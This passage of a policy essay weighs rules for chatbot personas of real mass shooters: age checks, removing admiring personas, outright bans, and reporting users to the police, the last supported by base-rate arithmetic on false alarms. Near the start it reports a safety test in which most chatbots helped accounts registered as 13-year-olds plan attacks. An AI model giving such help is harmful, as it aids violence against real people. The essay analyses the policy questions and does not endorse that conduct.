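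Keeping minors away from attacker personas is more burdensome because the platform has to find out how old its users are. Asking for a date of birth is not enough. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate used accounts for 13-year-olds, and eight of the ten chatbots still helped them plan attacks. Estimating age from behaviour will mistake some adults for minors, and those adults then have to prove their age to an outside company.

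The evidence on imitation gives only modest support for keeping minors away from attacker personas. The quickest imitators Langman described were all young teenagers, but five cases are too few to show that teenagers are more easily influenced in general. The content of the personas is a better reason. Most of the mass shooter characters that Graphika found seemed to exist for erotic role-play, and platforms should keep children out of erotic role-play with any character.

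OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that excluding teenagers from AI would leave them unprepared for adult life, and says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or similar purposes in a given week. That is a good argument against barring teenagers from chatbots, but it hardly applies to a rule about simulated killers. Character.AI's age limit is broader than such a rule because it covers chats with every character, but narrower because it covers only chats. Fortune reported that the company planned to let under-18s keep making videos and stories with characters, so a teenager could still put an attacker in a story unless Character.AI excludes attackers from those features too.

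Some teenagers will lie about their age or use another site. Running a model at home takes more effort, which will deter a curious 14-year-old more than a devoted one.

### Removing admiring personas

A stricter rule would remove personas that praise or romanticise an attacker and leave the rest. Many would be easy to identify from their profiles. Futurism found a persona of a Columbine attacker that described itself as "full of love". Others would be harder to identify, because a persona with a neutral profile can still speak admiringly of the attacker in conversation.

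To justify this rule by imitation, a platform would have to show that admiring personas are more dangerous than others, which the existing evidence doesn't show. In Wei and colleagues' tests, villains gave more unsafe answers than average and compassionate characters gave fewer, so a gentle boyfriend may be less likely to encourage violence than a menacing killer. The best argument for the rule is about notoriety, because someone who hopes for devoted fans may see a page of simulated boyfriends as a sign that such fans exist. But there is no evidence that this has influenced an attacker.

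The rule would deprive fans of a pastime and require the platform to pay some reviewers. Herberhold considers many members of the True Crime Community a greater danger to themselves than to others, so suddenly losing a character might also distress some vulnerable people. A platform could reduce that risk by announcing removals in advance.

Deleting characters one at a time after complaints would achieve little. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, found at least 16 versions of the Sandy Hook attacker on Character.AI and 20 of the Uvalde attacker. To enforce the rule, a platform has to look for the characters itself and deal with users who make them in bulk. A large company could do this. Lankford and Silva's worldwide dataset contains 857 attackers, so the list of people to look for would not be very long.

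Some users would go elsewhere to avoid restrictions. Graphika found extremist characters on all five platforms it searched, and forum members recommended less restrictive services to one another. People also share files describing characters, which others can download and use with an open model. Some who do this are highly skilled, but others are novices who rely on ready-made settings and advice.

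Nobody has counted how many users move elsewhere after a platform removes attacker personas, and that number alone would not show how much harm the removal prevented. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people use these personas and ten of them are at risk of becoming violent. When the platform removes the personas, 9,000 users lose interest and 1,000 find them elsewhere. About nine of the ten would stop if they are typical users, but all ten may carry on if they are among the most devoted, and the platform's safeguards would no longer reach them.

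If users switch to private models when public personas are removed, the effect of removal also depends on how personas do harm. An open model on someone's own computer can still agree with him for hours, so removal would do little to stop that. But a private model has no public profile or chat count, so it adds nothing to the attacker's fame. Removal could therefore still reduce whatever reward the public characters offered to future attackers, even if every devoted fan switched to a private model.

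### A ban on every real attacker

A complete ban on attacker personas would remove critical and educational ones along with admiring ones. To justify it by the risk of imitation, evidence would have to show that a chatbot speaking as a real attacker is dangerous whatever it says. An experiment could measure this effect of identity by presenting the same words from different speakers, but nobody has done one. Precaution doesn't make up for the missing evidence, because people would lose more under a complete ban than under any other restriction.

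Suppose a museum devoted to a massacre lets visitors question a chatbot that plays one of the perpetrators, now dead. The chatbot answers only with sentences from his trial testimony and displays the page each one came from. Curators have read every possible answer, survivors have helped choose them, and the exhibit stands beside an account of the victims. This is an attacker persona, but it has an editor and a fixed text, like a newspaper story. A sensible rule would distinguish it from a version in which a language model made up his replies, because those replies might express remorse he never felt.

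A novelist who spends a month interviewing a chatbot version of a real killer is also using an attacker persona, but no one else talks to the character, and she chooses what to publish. To stop her, a company would have to search private writing for real names, a large intrusion for little benefit. Banning only personas that users share with the public would not affect her. A would-be attacker could also claim to be writing a novel, but a chatbot could step out of character when he talks about hurting people, whether or not his claim is true.

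A restriction on personas of attackers could also cover the actor who shot Abraham Lincoln in 1865, though hardly anyone would object to a persona of him in a history lesson. Lincoln's children are long dead, and few people today see the actor as a model. But a fixed cut-off date would be a poor way to exempt him, because some of the killers Langman studied took historical figures as role models, and a dictator who died in 1945 still has admirers. It would be better to ask whether people now celebrate the attacker and whether those he bereaved are still alive, although someone would have to judge each case.

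The last hard case, a persona of someone awaiting trial, has already occurred. When Graphika found close to a dozen characters based on the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, no court had convicted him. Such a persona may confess, boast or explain his motives, all of it invented. If he is innocent, the persona falsely shows him admitting to murder. Even if he is guilty, potential jurors might see the fake confession before the trial. Platforms therefore have good reason to ban personas of people awaiting trial, even if they allow some personas of people whose guilt is beyond doubt.

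### Dignity, impersonation and children

Some objections to these characters would remain even if researchers proved that the characters never inspired an attack. The most obvious concerns the families of the dead. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, reported that in March 2025 Megan Garcia, who was already suing Character.AI over her son's death, found chatbots of him on the platform. Her lawyers objected. Futurism's *Insult to Injury* connects her discovery with the characters of murdered schoolchildren that Futurism's reporters had found earlier. Character.AI removed only some of those characters when the reporters pointed them out.

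A character that speaks as someone's dead child uses the child for entertainment, and a parent would understandably want it removed even if it didn't spread imitation. The parents of a murdered child have a similar complaint about a persona that presents the killer as a sweet boyfriend, but a weaker one about a sober portrayal. Families don't have a veto over books about the person who killed their child, and they may disagree with one another about what they want. Dignity therefore supports removing personas of victims and personas that portray attackers admiringly, but not a complete ban. It is also a stronger reason to act against public characters than private ones, because relatives can come across public ones in a search.

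Impersonation is a different wrong, mainly because the chatbot attributes invented words to a real person, since users generally know they are not talking to that person. An accused person has a strong claim against this, much stronger than a convicted killer's. If Character.AI applied its consent rule literally, a living attacker who wanted fame could authorize an official chatbot of himself, but a museum could not make one of a dead attacker because he could not give permission. Impersonation is a better reason to protect victims and accused people than to restrict personas of killers in general.

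Protecting children justifies keeping them away from sexual and violent role-play, but it doesn't justify removing the same characters for adults.

| Policy | Dignity of victims and families | Impersonation | Protection of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping out of character after a threat | No | No | Yes, for minors |
| Not promoting attacker personas | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Keeping minors away | No | No | Yes |
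| Removing admiring personas | Yes | Partly | No |
| Banning all personas of real attackers | No | Only for people awaiting trial | No |
| Reporting users to the police | No | No | No |

The table shows which policies each of the three grounds could justify without any claim about imitation. An adult user's own threat is enough to justify the AI stepping out of character, without any of these grounds.

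### Reporting users to the police

A company could go further and report users of attacker personas to the police. To justify this, it would have to know which users are dangerous. That is extremely difficult to determine because so few of them are.

Suppose that one million people use the personas and ten of them would go on to attack. The company has software that reads their chats, catches 99% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Then

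true alarms = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Software that correctly classifies 99% of future attackers and 99% of harmless users would still flag about 1,000 harmless users for every future attacker it caught, because there are 100,000 harmless users for each attacker.

The example makes the software look better than it would be in practice. Ten attackers per million is about 22 times the ordinary rate among American students. At the ordinary rate, a million users would include fewer than one attacker, and only one alarm in about 22,000 would be right. Nobody has software as accurate as the example assumes. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that even health professionals, who may know a person's history and access to weapons, struggle to assess threats. A company often has only the chat. Role-play makes its task harder,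 because someone acting out a scene about a school shooting may use violent language in every message without meaning any of it.

Human reviewers would help. If they were as accurate as the software and made their mistakes independently, they would confirm 9.8 of the 9.9 true alarms and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so one report in 11 would be correct. But they would be reading the same chats and might misjudge the same stories. The company could also set a much stricter standard. If that reduced false alarms to one in 100,000 users but caught only half the attackers, the company would report five attackers and ten harmless people.

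A report to the police prevents an attack only if they recognise the danger and can do something about it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the guns that police had taken from the attacker's home were later back in the household. Someone might reasonably accept 1,000 unnecessary police visits to prevent one massacre. But if it took 1,000 visits to reach each attacker, and the police stopped only one in ten of them, each prevented attack would take about 10,000 visits. Few police forces could investigate that many people carefully.

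Reports are more defensible when they concern a specific threat, because the base rate is higher. If one in 100 people who described a definite plan would carry it out, the same software would be right about half the time:

0.99 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

Most known referrals are of this kind. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and she now faces a felony charge. Neither company's report depended on whether the user admired an earlier attacker.

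OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Mother Jones put the number of ChatGPT users at over 800 million, which works out to about one referral for every four million users. If the company had wrongly reported 1% of users, it would have sent the police about eight million names. It evidently uses a very strict standard, but we can't tell how many dangerous people that standard misses. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates.

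A referral can have serious consequences long before a trial. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI reported conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. With an attacker persona, that omission could matter a great deal, because investigators could not tell whether the user or the character had brought up violence first.

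*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for AI companies to report conversations to the police, based partly on the rules that let therapists and email providers break confidentiality. The conversation must reveal a risk of serious physical harm, and a person must review it before the company reports it. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for someone who is clearly preparing an attack but has not named a date or place. The company should send only the necessary information and tell its users in advance what it reports. An ordinary chat with a simulated killer would not meet these conditions, but a detailed threat might, whether or not the user made it to a persona.

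Cheon and colleagues examined the public policies of six large American AI companies. Only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to make a referral, and none disclosed exactly which facts would lead to one. The researchers treat using a conversation to punish its author as a separate question from using it to prevent harm. Some laws on threats were written for threats that reach another person, and it is unclear whether writing to a chatbot counts.

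A legal duty to report could make these problems worse. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a duty to protect or warn would clarify the law, but Fortune (2026) describes how such a duty could backfire if companies responded by monitoring less. Diab instead expects companies to avoid liability by reporting anything ambiguous. He also discusses a proposal to send reports to an independent body of threat assessment specialists instead of directly to the police. This would spare some harmless people a police visit, but the specialists would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and would know little about the people who wrote them.

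Reporting users to the police is also the policy most likely to drive them to open models. Someone who thinks a dark conversation could lead to a police visit has a strong reason to have it on his own computer, where no company can notice or respond to a threat. Banning his account without telling anyone can also drive him elsewhere. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by letting her "go use some alternative chatbot". If a user has made no specific threat, it is usually better to keep him talking to a chatbot that has stopped playing the killer.
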